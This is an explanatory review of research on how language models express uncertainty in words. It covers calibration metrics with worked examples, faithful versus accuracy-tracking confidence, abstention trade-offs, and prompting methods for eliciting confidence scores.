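# Expressing uncertainty in natural language: can language models tell people how sure they are?

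## What it means for a model to say how sure it is

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Chatbots built on these models answer questions about medicine, law, history and computer code. Some of their answers are wrong, and most of the wrong answers sound as confident as the right ones. Research on expressing uncertainty in natural language, which many papers call verbalized uncertainty, aims to have models indicate how likely an answer is to be right, either with a number ("80% sure") or with a hedge, a word or phrase that marks doubt ("probably", "I think").

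*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counts 53 publications on expressing uncertainty in natural language, excluding surveys, the earliest from 2022. To show why this research is needed, the paper opens with a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

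### Four quantities in one exchange

Suppose a woman who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks two chatbots whether it interacts with ibuprofen. One replies, "No, ibuprofen and sertraline do not interact." The other replies, "I don't think they interact, but I'm not sure, so ask a pharmacist before you take both."

Both replies contain the same false claim. Sertraline is an SSRI, a type of antidepressant, and ibuprofen is an NSAID, a type of anti-inflammatory painkiller. According to the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, taking an SSRI with an NSAID significantly raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. The NHS page *Taking ibuprofen and codeine with other medicines and herbal supplements* also lists sertraline among the medicines to mention to a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen combined with codeine. The hedge in the second reply did not make the claim any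 truer. To explain what the hedge did do, we need to distinguish four quantities.

- **Truth.** The two drugs interact or they do not, and no choice of wording alters that.
- **Internal confidence.** This is how strongly the model favours its answer. Researchers estimate it from the token probabilities, from the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes) or from how consistently the model repeats the answer when they ask again. Say it comes out at 0.55 for both chatbots.
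- **Stated confidence.** This is what the text conveys: near certainty in the flat reply, a good deal less in the hedged one.
- **Reader's confidence.** This is the probability the woman gives to the claim once she has read the reply, and it has a large say in whether she takes the tablet.

"Confidence" is a slightly unfortunate word for the second of these. Here it means a measurable preference among possible outputs, and we can use it without settling whether a language model has beliefs or feels doubt.

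*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a toy case in which a person's confidence in a model's answer is about twice the model's own. The right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, but the model picks C, with an internal confidence of 0.46. A person who sees only the question and the model's explanation of C puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

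### Where the information goes missing

A model can strongly favour a false answer, for instance because the falsehood is common in its training text. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite several studies of such errors, which models make with high internal confidence. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, observe that a token probability describes how likely a wording is, whereas a person who asks a question wants to know how likely the answer is to be correct. If the right answer could be "stomach bleeding", "bleeding in the gut" or "gastrointestinal haemorrhage", the model may split its probability among them and look unsure of a fact on which all three agree.

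Some confidence figures cannot be probabilities that an answer is right. Exactly one option in a four-way multiple-choice question is right, so a model's confidences in the four should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals far above that. Depending on how confidence was estimated, they ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer and from roughly 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own, even though who supplied an answer doesn't affect whether it is right.

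Models lose more information when they turn internal confidence into stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 publicly available models score their own confidence from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, they compared these scores with the probabilities the models assigned to their chosen options. Across questions, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Zhang and colleagues describe the written score as a lossy channel. If a model writes 9 or 10 for nearly everything, many different internal states produce the same score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which small models (3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time,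 right or wrong, although their internals held an informative signal.

The reader never sees the 0.55. As Steyvers and colleagues point out, people usually have only the language to go on, and it strongly affects whether they rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". This influence is useful when the wording reflects something real, but otherwise it is a hazard.

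If a model always overstates its confidence by 20 points, a reader who knows this can subtract the 20 points and work out how sure the model is. But nobody can tell from the text alone how sure a model is if it writes "10 out of 10" after every answer. A pharmacist reading the flat reply would still catch the mistake, but only from her own knowledge, so she would have had little need to ask.

### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

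Before today's chatbots, researchers were already arguing for telling people how uncertain a model is. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) opens by criticizing research on algorithmic transparency, the effort to show people how a model behaves, for focusing mostly on explainability, or giving reasons for a model's outputs. Reasons may not be enough for someone who has to judge whether the model is wrong or has too little information for the task. The paper's running example is a system that helps diagnose breast cancer. Because the disease is more common in older patients, the data may include few young patients, and the system may err more often on them. A doctor could learn exactly which test results pushed the system towards "no cancer" and still have no idea that its data included very few patients like hers.

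A probability helps with that worry, and a person can also weigh it against what is at stake. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is p and the harm of a false alarm counts as 1, reporting "healthy" has an expected harm of 100p and reporting "cancer" has an expected harm of 1 − p. Reporting "cancer" is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The most likely diagnosis is "no cancer" at both p = 4% and p = 0.1%, but the better report is "cancer" at 4% and "healthy" at 0.1%. Someone who sees only the most likely diagnosis can't tell these cases apart. The woman with the headache is in a similar position, since waiting to ask a pharmacist would do her little harm and a bleed could do her a lot.

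Liao and Vaughan separate a functional understanding of a model (what it can do and where its limits lie) from a mechanistic one (which parts and processes produce the output). A stated confidence is much closer to the functional kind, since it concerns how often answers like this one are right and leaves open how the model arrived at them. Either kind of understanding can exist without the other. An engineer might trace every step by which a model produced a date and still not know whether the date is correct. A weather service can attach honest probabilities to a model's output even if nobody in the audience understands how the model works.

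Outsiders can audit a model's stated confidence, which gives it a practical advantage over the model's explanations of its own answers. Liao and Vaughan reproduce a case from early tests of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues. The model translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun and, when asked why, answered that the masculine is usually the default form. It then listed "teacher" among the professions whose default is feminine. In a fresh session, it also translated "The teacher is here" with a masculine noun, and explained that the default is usually masculine. Each explanation sounds plausible alone, but comparing them shows that they cannot both describe how the model chooses. There is no agreed method for checking such explanations. To check stated confidence, one collects the answers that the model marked 80% and counts how many were right. This requires many answers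 and a way to grade them, but no access to the model's internals.

Uncertainty estimates have to be calibrated and have to concern something the person cares about. Bhatt and colleagues insist on calibration, meaning that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right, because a miscalibrated estimate is false information. On the second condition, Liao and Vaughan describe an experiment in which 30 programmers used a code-completion tool that highlighted tokens to show uncertainty. Highlighting the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability helped them little, but highlighting the tokens that a second model predicted they would need to edit made them faster.

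### Ten answers, two models, three scores

How good a set of confidence figures is depends on what you measure. Suppose two models give the same ten answers, six of them right. Model A attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Model B attaches 90% to five answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other five, only one of which is right. The three common scores rate the models as follows.

| | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
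|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

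All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model B has one bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 1.0, a gap of 0.1, and one with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.2, a gap of 0.3. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. Model B is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the second, but the ECE does not show the direction of either error. The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten of Model B's answers are in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE drops to 0.10.

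**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under Model A every pair is a tie, so the score is 12/24, or 0.5, the same as guessing. Under Model B the five right answers at 90% have higher confidence than all four wrong ones, which gives 20 points, and the one right answer at 50% ties with all four, which adds 2. The score is 22/24, or 0.92. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so it would score Model A at 0, although they too treat 0.5 as chance. In their experiments, the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an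 AUROC of 0.75 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.59 for people who had read its ordinary explanations.

The **Brier score** is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For Model A that is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. For Model B it is (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.5² + 4 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.13. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence p equals the real probability q that the answer is right. The expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, this is 0.24 if the stated confidence is 60% and 0.33 if it is 90%.

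The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, and for answers in groups like these it can be split exactly into three terms. The first is 0.24, the score for stating the overall accuracy every time. The second is added to it and is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 for Model A and 0.05 for Model B. The third is subtracted and is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall 60%, which is 0 for Model A and 0.16 for Model B. Model B's miscalibration raises its score by much less than its discrimination lowers it, giving 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.16 = 0.13.

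Suppose someone using each model has time to check five of its ten answers. Model A, which is perfectly calibrated, doesn't help her choose which five. If she picks at random, she will find two of the four errors on average. With Model B, she can check the five answers marked 50% and find all four. Model A's figure would correct someone who thought the model was nearly always right, but it is otherwise like a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. It describes the model overall, not the particular answer she wants to know about. Bhatt and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier that always outputs the overall frequencies is perfectly calibrated but makes no useful predictions.

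Model B's fault is also easier to fix. If the pattern held on new questions, a developer could relabel 90% as 100% and 50% as 20%, which would bring the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.08 and leave the AUROC unchanged. (Ten answers are far too few to justify labelling anything 100%.) Relabelling can't help Model A, because it gives every answer the same label.

Real systems lie somewhere between the two. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for realistic factual questions, and most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. That range may have shifted, since two of the models behind it, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. If it withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong, it also withholds 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still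 about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. They propose that the model instead give its doubtful answers with hedges that match its internal confidence, which they call faithful uncertainty. Users then still get the correct answers, but the hedges have to differ from one answer to the next. A model that put "I'm not sure" in front of everything would, like Model A, give users no way to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

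## Choosing what the stated confidence should match

When a model's output says "I am 70% sure", the figure could mean that about 70% of the answers given with it are true. It could also mean that the model would give a compatible answer about 70% of the time if asked the same question repeatedly. Developers have to choose between these standards, because a figure that meets one can badly miss the other, and the two require different tests and training data.

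Most calibration research aims for confidence that tracks correctness, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes. The other aim, faithful uncertainty, comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They argue that a model equally likely to output two contradictory answers to the same question should hedge whichever one it gives.

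Their score compares two numbers for each claim in a reply. To get the internal confidence, one asks the model the question many more times and counts contradictions:

internal confidence = 1 − (samples that contradict the claim / all samples)

The second number, decisiveness, is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based on its wording alone. In practice, another language model estimates it. A reply's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers across all its claims.

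If 9 of 20 further samples contradict the chatbots' denial of any interaction between ibuprofen and sertraline, the internal confidence is 1 − 9/20 = 0.55. If the flat reply reads as 0.95 and the hedged one as 0.50, their faithfulness scores are 0.60 and 0.95. The denial is false in both replies, but this doesn't affect either score.

That makes faithfulness easy to check, because it can be judged from one reply without knowing the right answer. By contrast, a single answer marked 70% can't show whether the 70% was accurate. In their 2026 position paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. But a patient reading the reply wants to know about the drugs, not how consistently the model answers.

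The choice matters little if a model's internal confidence is calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated confidence by sampling answers and comparing their meanings. They found that it closely matched accuracy in base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. If such a model faithfully reports 70% confidence, it will be right about 70% of the time.

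### The same mistake every time

The two aims conflict when a model is consistently wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by sampling 15 answers to each question in addition to the model's default answer. They called a wrong default answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it did. No sample contradicts the answer, so the formula above gives an internal confidence of 1. A perfectly faithful model would therefore state the wrong answer without hedging, while a model aiming for accuracy should express considerable doubt if any information available to it indicates the error.

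Self-consistent errors don't seem to become rarer as models get larger. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors held steady or rose slightly with size, while errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer. The models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a related result with a looser criterion. In one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations had a certainty above 0.5.

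Many of these errors can still be detected. Tan and colleagues tested several confidence signals on sets that mixed right answers with self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. Its poor performance was almost inevitable, because they had chosen the errors for their consistency. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's activations. These reached 0.75 to 0.86 on the dataset they were trained on. Adding activations from a second model that read the same answer raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

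So a developer who matches stated confidence to accuracy can use evidence that a consistency-based target ignores, including evidence from outside the model. The probes did worse on a dataset they had not seen in training (0.69 to 0.79), which limits their use in a chatbot that takes questions on any topic.

### What silence costs

Readers care about the truth, but Yona and colleagues would settle for stated confidence that describes the model, because they think models may never separate truths from errors well enough to keep the errors out. In their view, most gains in factual accuracy have come from putting more facts into models, and few from making models better at identifying which facts they have. As evidence, they cite theoretical results on the limits of verifying facts, the poor performance of truth probes on unfamiliar data, and an attempt to train models to confess their errors,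 which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations.

Their numbers are for abstention and come from the simulation described earlier, in which withholding the least confident answers cut errors from 25% to 5%. They drew confidence scores for 25,000 right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that the drawback of withholding answers came from poor discrimination, not miscalibration.

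The 5% is a share of all questions asked, including those the model declines. If the model would get 750 of every 1,000 questions right, losses of 52%, 28% and under 5% of those right answers work out as follows.

| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 390 | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 210 | 540 | 50 | 8% |
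| 0.95 | under 38 | over 712 | 50 | under 7% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, about one in eight of the answers a user gets is still wrong. Cutting that to one in twenty would require the model to withhold far more of its right answers, about 97% of them with the distributions that Yona and colleagues used. The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near the top, and a real model with the same AUROC could do much better or worse. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against right answers kept, because a single AUROC may not show how many right answers a model must withhold to meet a given error target.

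The trade-off also shows up in real models. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most of the leading models that Yona and colleagues plotted answered nearly everything and made many errors. The models with fewer errors declined many questions they could have got right. Tran (2026) reports a small example in *Not One Belief*. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 trivia questions wrongly and stuck to a wrong answer when asked again. When given the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right.

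### Answering flatly, abstaining or hedging

Yona and colleagues redefine a hallucination as an error stated with confidence, to make room for hedged answers. In their example, a model has 60% internal confidence in each of a group of answers. If that confidence is calibrated, 60 out of 100 such answers are right, but neither the model nor the reader can tell which.

The value of each policy depends on how much the reader loses by acting on a wrong answer. Suppose acting on a right answer gains her 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses her c points. If she knows an answer is 60% likely to be right, acting on it gains her 0.6 − 0.4c points on average, so she should act only if c is below 1.5. Suppose also that she acts on every unhedged answer, but on a hedged one only when she would gain points on average.

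| Policy for the 100 answers | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Points if c = 0.5 | Points if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flatly | 60 | 40 | +40 | −100 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge ("about 60% sure") | 60 | 40 | +40 | 0 |

Flat answers serve her well when mistakes do little harm, as in a pub quiz, but badly when mistakes are serious. Abstention protects her from serious mistakes but is useless for the quiz. The hedge does as well as the better of the two in both columns, because she knows the stakes and can decide whether to act on the answer. In the last column she could also do better than 0 by using the hedged answer as a lead and checking it. Yona and colleagues call this reliable utility, and compare it with the way we trust a doctor who tells us which diagnoses are firm and which are guesses.

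The hedge's benefit depends on the answers actually being right 60% of the time. Suppose that only 30 of the 100 answers are right, although the model's internal confidence is still 60%, and that c = 1. The hedge is just as faithful as before, but the reader, who expects to gain 20 points, loses 40. The case for faithful uncertainty as an aid to decisions is therefore partly a case for calibration, because faithful hedges help only to the extent that internal confidence tracks accuracy. Where it doesn't, a faithful hedge passes the model's error on to the reader.

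### Is the faithful target easier to reach?

Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs only information it already contains to express its own confidence, whereas it would need information about the outside world to know whether an answer is true. The confidence can be computed from the weights, so the model only has to detect a confidence of 0.6 and choose a suitable hedge, whether or not 0.6 corresponds to anything in the world. They conclude that the problem is solvable in principle, but grant that current models express their confidence poorly.

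I think this is the weakest step in the argument, because "computable" is a broad term. An engineer can compute the internal confidence by asking the question 20 times and comparing the answers, but a model writing a single reply has no access to the other 19.

In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to summarize, in one reply, all the answers they might give and how likely each was. To score a summary, they had a second model guess missing words in new answers from the first model, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The score measures how much the two sets of guesses differed, so lower is better. The summaries did not consistently beat the default answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the default answer scored 91, a requested summary 94 and a summary after step-by-step reasoning 96. On 36% of questions, the reasoning led this model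 to list several options although its samples all agreed on one. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem either. Summaries improved only when the researchers gave the model its own sampled answers. With 20 of them, the score fell to 84.

The evidence is more encouraging for adding a single hedge, which is a smaller task than listing all the possible answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers, added hedges that reflected how much they varied, and trained the model on the hedged answers. They report that this narrows the gap between the confidence the model states and the variation in its answers, without changing which answers it gives. Models therefore seem able to learn faithful hedging for short answers, but the evidence for this comes from training experiments like this one, not from the fact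 that the target lies inside the model.

Another option is to use a probe to estimate confidence from the model's internals. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the probabilities that a forecasting model stated with those that a probe read from its activations. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time. The probe's calibration error was about half that of the stated probabilities (0.044 against 0.093), although both separated right from wrong forecasts equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe used the model's internal state as input, but the researchers trained it to predict whether forecasts were correct.

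"Internal state" also needs a precise definition, because different measures of it disagree. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC for ratings in words and 0.20 for numbers. For confidence computed from token probabilities, the difference was only 0.02. A rating may therefore reflect a real internal state, the model's readiness to stand by its answer, and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Tran followed four measures through conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that they changed differently on the same turns. When the user simply asked again, the model's stated confidence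 fell, while the probability it assigned to its wording often rose. A developer who promises faithful uncertainty has to say which measure the words should match. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same for any evaluation of calibration.

Even complete success would not remove the self-consistent errors. Yona and colleagues accept this, call such errors "honest mistakes", and expect that only more knowledge will remove them.

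### Objections to faithful uncertainty

Work on hedging could draw effort away from making models more accurate. Yona and colleagues reply that the two complement each other, that companies already have strong reasons to build knowledgeable models, and that models can still become much more factually accurate in newer areas such as image understanding. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out a developer hedging errors instead of fixing them. If only confident errors count as hallucinations, more hedging alone would lower the reported hallucination rate. Yona and colleagues guard against this by insisting on measuring faithfulness answer by answer, since a model that hedged everything would score badly on the answers it gives consistently.

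Another commercial objection is that users may prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome, especially when they write or code. Yona and colleagues answer that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that in a long reply a hedge can attach to one date or one line of code. This addresses the complaint about constant hedging better than the preference for decisive answers, because users may most want confidence on the factual questions where doubt is warranted.

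The most serious objection to settling for faithfulness comes from researchers who think that models represent truth internally and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues welcome the search, but they doubt that one representation of truth covers the many obscure facts, and they point out that usable confidence signals already exist. They also cite findings that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, express their confidence better even though they hallucinate more. Kirchhof and colleagues found no such advantage in the four reasoning models they tested, although their task, describing every possible answer, is harder than rating one. Tan and colleagues' results partly support the objection. Their probes caught many errors that consistency missed, but were less accurate on unfamiliar data, as Yona and colleagues would predict.

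### Medical, search and coding assistants

There is a strong case for matching a medical assistant's stated confidence to its accuracy. A false reassurance about taking two drugs together can harm a patient even if the model repeats it consistently. A hospital can also grade the model's answers to its patients' most common questions and adjust the stated figures until answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten. It will have too few graded cases for rare diseases and unusual drug combinations, so a faithful hedge is the better fallback there, since it at least shows that the model's answer is unstable. Abstention makes sense when a mistake could be grave and the patient can easily call a pharmacist, but abstaining as a general policy would withhold a lot of correct advice. Among the results that Yona and colleagues collected, the best AUROC for separating GPT-4's correct answers to medical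 questions from its wrong ones was 0.79.

A search assistant can use its internal confidence to decide whether to look something up before it answers. If repeated samples disagree, a search is probably worth the time. Yona and colleagues argue that without such a signal, a model will search for facts it already knows or fail to search for those it doesn't. Checking for disagreement misses self-consistent errors, because the samples agree. Once the assistant has searched, its earlier confidence is out of date. In Tran's experiments, one retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67–76% of persistent errors on trivia questions. A sentence without the answer corrected at most 16% under any of Tran's scoring methods, and made as many as 70% of right answers wrong. The confidence stated with the final answer should therefore match how often answers based on such evidence are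 true.

A coding assistant can often check whether it is right by running the code, which makes accuracy an unusually easy target for its stated confidence. Tests don't cover everything, though, and flagging lines that the model would write differently on another attempt shows the programmer where to look. These may not be the most useful flags, because in the code-completion experiment described earlier, programmers gained more from highlights that predicted what they would need to edit.

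## Obtaining a confidence estimate from the model

Stating a suitable confidence in a reply requires first estimating it. Some methods need only the text of the model's replies, which any chatbot user can get. Others need token probabilities, which many companies don't release for their models, or activations, which are available only to people who run the model themselves. The methods also differ in how much extra text the model must generate, from a few words per answer to ten or more complete answers.

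### Asking for a number

The method that uses the least compute is to add a line to the prompt, such as "give the probability that your answer is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0", and read the number from the reply. It requires only text and adds only a few tokens.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) obtained confidence estimates from five chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Newer models have since replaced all five, but later studies still use the paper's prompts. The models answered 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Another model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

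In the one-stage prompt, the model gives its answer and a probability in the same reply. In the two-stage prompt, it answers first, and a second message asks for the probability. Tian and colleagues also asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest. They borrowed this from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. For comparison, they sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one. These are some of the calibration errors (ECE, lower is better) for GPT-3.5:

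| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Number, one stage, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number, one stage, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Number, two stages, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Number, two stages, four guesses | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Number, two stages, reasoning before the answer | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
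| Phrase, values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, values fitted to accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number in the same reply as its answer gave better calibration than drawing ten samples on all three datasets, with about a tenth of the computation. Asking for four guesses instead of one helped a great deal on SciQ and TruthfulQA, perhaps because the model then has to leave some probability for the alternatives. When the model gave a single guess, asking for the number in a second message made calibration worse, and having it reason step by step first made little difference. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 20 percentage points even with the best numeric prompt.

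GPT-4 did better on trivia, with an ECE of 0.024 for a single guess compared with 0.078 for ten samples, but its errors on TruthfulQA were almost as large as GPT-3.5's. With Claude 1, asking for one guess and a number was worse than sampling on both SciQ and TruthfulQA.

Llama-2-70B-Chat's written numbers had a lower ECE than sampling on all three datasets, meaning they were closer to the model's accuracy on average. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.071 with a single guess. But on two of the datasets, the written numbers were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which made them less useful for deciding which answers to check. Tian and colleagues measured this by tracking accuracy as they included less and less confident answers, then taking the area under that curve. (They call it AUC, but it is not the AUROC.) The area fell from 0.865 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.707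 to 0.648 on SciQ, but rose from 0.407 to 0.502 on TruthfulQA.

### Numbers from newer models

Recent models still tend to give very high confidence scores. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, put 123 answers in the 90–100 band, with an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but about 83% of them were right. A developer could relabel that band "83%", but nearly every answer would then get the same label. In a second condition, with buried evidence, five of the model's 123 scored answers fell below 90, and only one of those five was right. Low scores may be informative when they appear, though five answers are too few to be sure. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores over more bands.

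On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). A model that was right equally often and stated 76% every time would score 0.182, so Opus's confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was right 55% of the time and scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by stating 55% every time.

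*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why ranking models by ECE can mislead. Suppose two models state 90% confidence after every answer, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, even though they express the same confidence. The paper makes fairer comparisons, including one restricted to questions that both models get right or both get wrong. In these comparisons, many apparent advantages of larger models and of reasoning models shrink, and some reverse. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 compared with 0.124 for the older Opus 4.1, but it was also more accurate (76% against 67%), so part of the improvement may come from making fewer mistakes.

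### How the wording of the request matters

Early studies disagreed about whether the confidence models express in writing is reliable. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, suspected that differences in prompts caused the disagreement, and tested 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 datasets. Some prompts used the phrase "confidence score" and others "the probability that your answer is correct". The prompts also differed in the scale they used and in whether they explained what the score should take into account or included examples.

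The best prompt depended on the size of the model. For models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for a probability helped most, while examples and ranked guesses made the scores considerably worse. For larger models, the best prompt combined a request for a probability, a fuller explanation, five examples and the phrase "best guess", which brought the average calibration error down to 7 points. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, often copied the scores in the examples, and its scores were almost unrelated to whether it was right. No prompt removed the general overconfidence, and accuracy varied much more between datasets than the models' confidence did.

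Newer models seem less sensitive to small changes in wording. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of the same request on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the scores. The two wordings therefore ranked answers similarly, but the scores themselves could still differ, because adding ten points to every score from one wording would not change the correlation. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence changed the scores more than rewording the request for an answer, and that models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks nevertheless use a single wording. A published calibration figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer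 who changes the prompt should measure calibration again.

### Asking for a phrase from a fixed list

A developer can also give the model a list of phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and ask it to pick one. This requires the same access and computation as asking for a number. To score the result or combine it with other estimates, the developer then has to assign each phrase a probability.

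Tian and colleagues converted the model's phrases into probabilities in two ways. The first used the values that 123 people had given the phrases in a social media survey. The second used questions with known answers to measure how often the model was right when it chose each phrase. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the fitted ones. The area under the accuracy curve, which reflects how well the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones, barely changed, falling from 0.835 with the survey values to 0.828 with the fitted ones.

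The phrases therefore carried about as much information as before, but the model didn't use them as people do, which is the typical failure of this method. If answers marked "likely" are right only half the time, a developer who knows this can correct for it, but a reader who sees only the word "likely" can't. The phrases are also coarse, since all answers with the same phrase get the same probability.

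### Asking whether the answer is true

In the method usually called P(True), the developer shows the model a question and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". For example, if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.54 and "False" 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens, the confidence is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60.

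This method takes one short extra call and requires the probability of a single token. If a company doesn't release that probability, one can ask the question repeatedly and count how often the model replies "True", as Tian and colleagues did, but each repetition adds another call.

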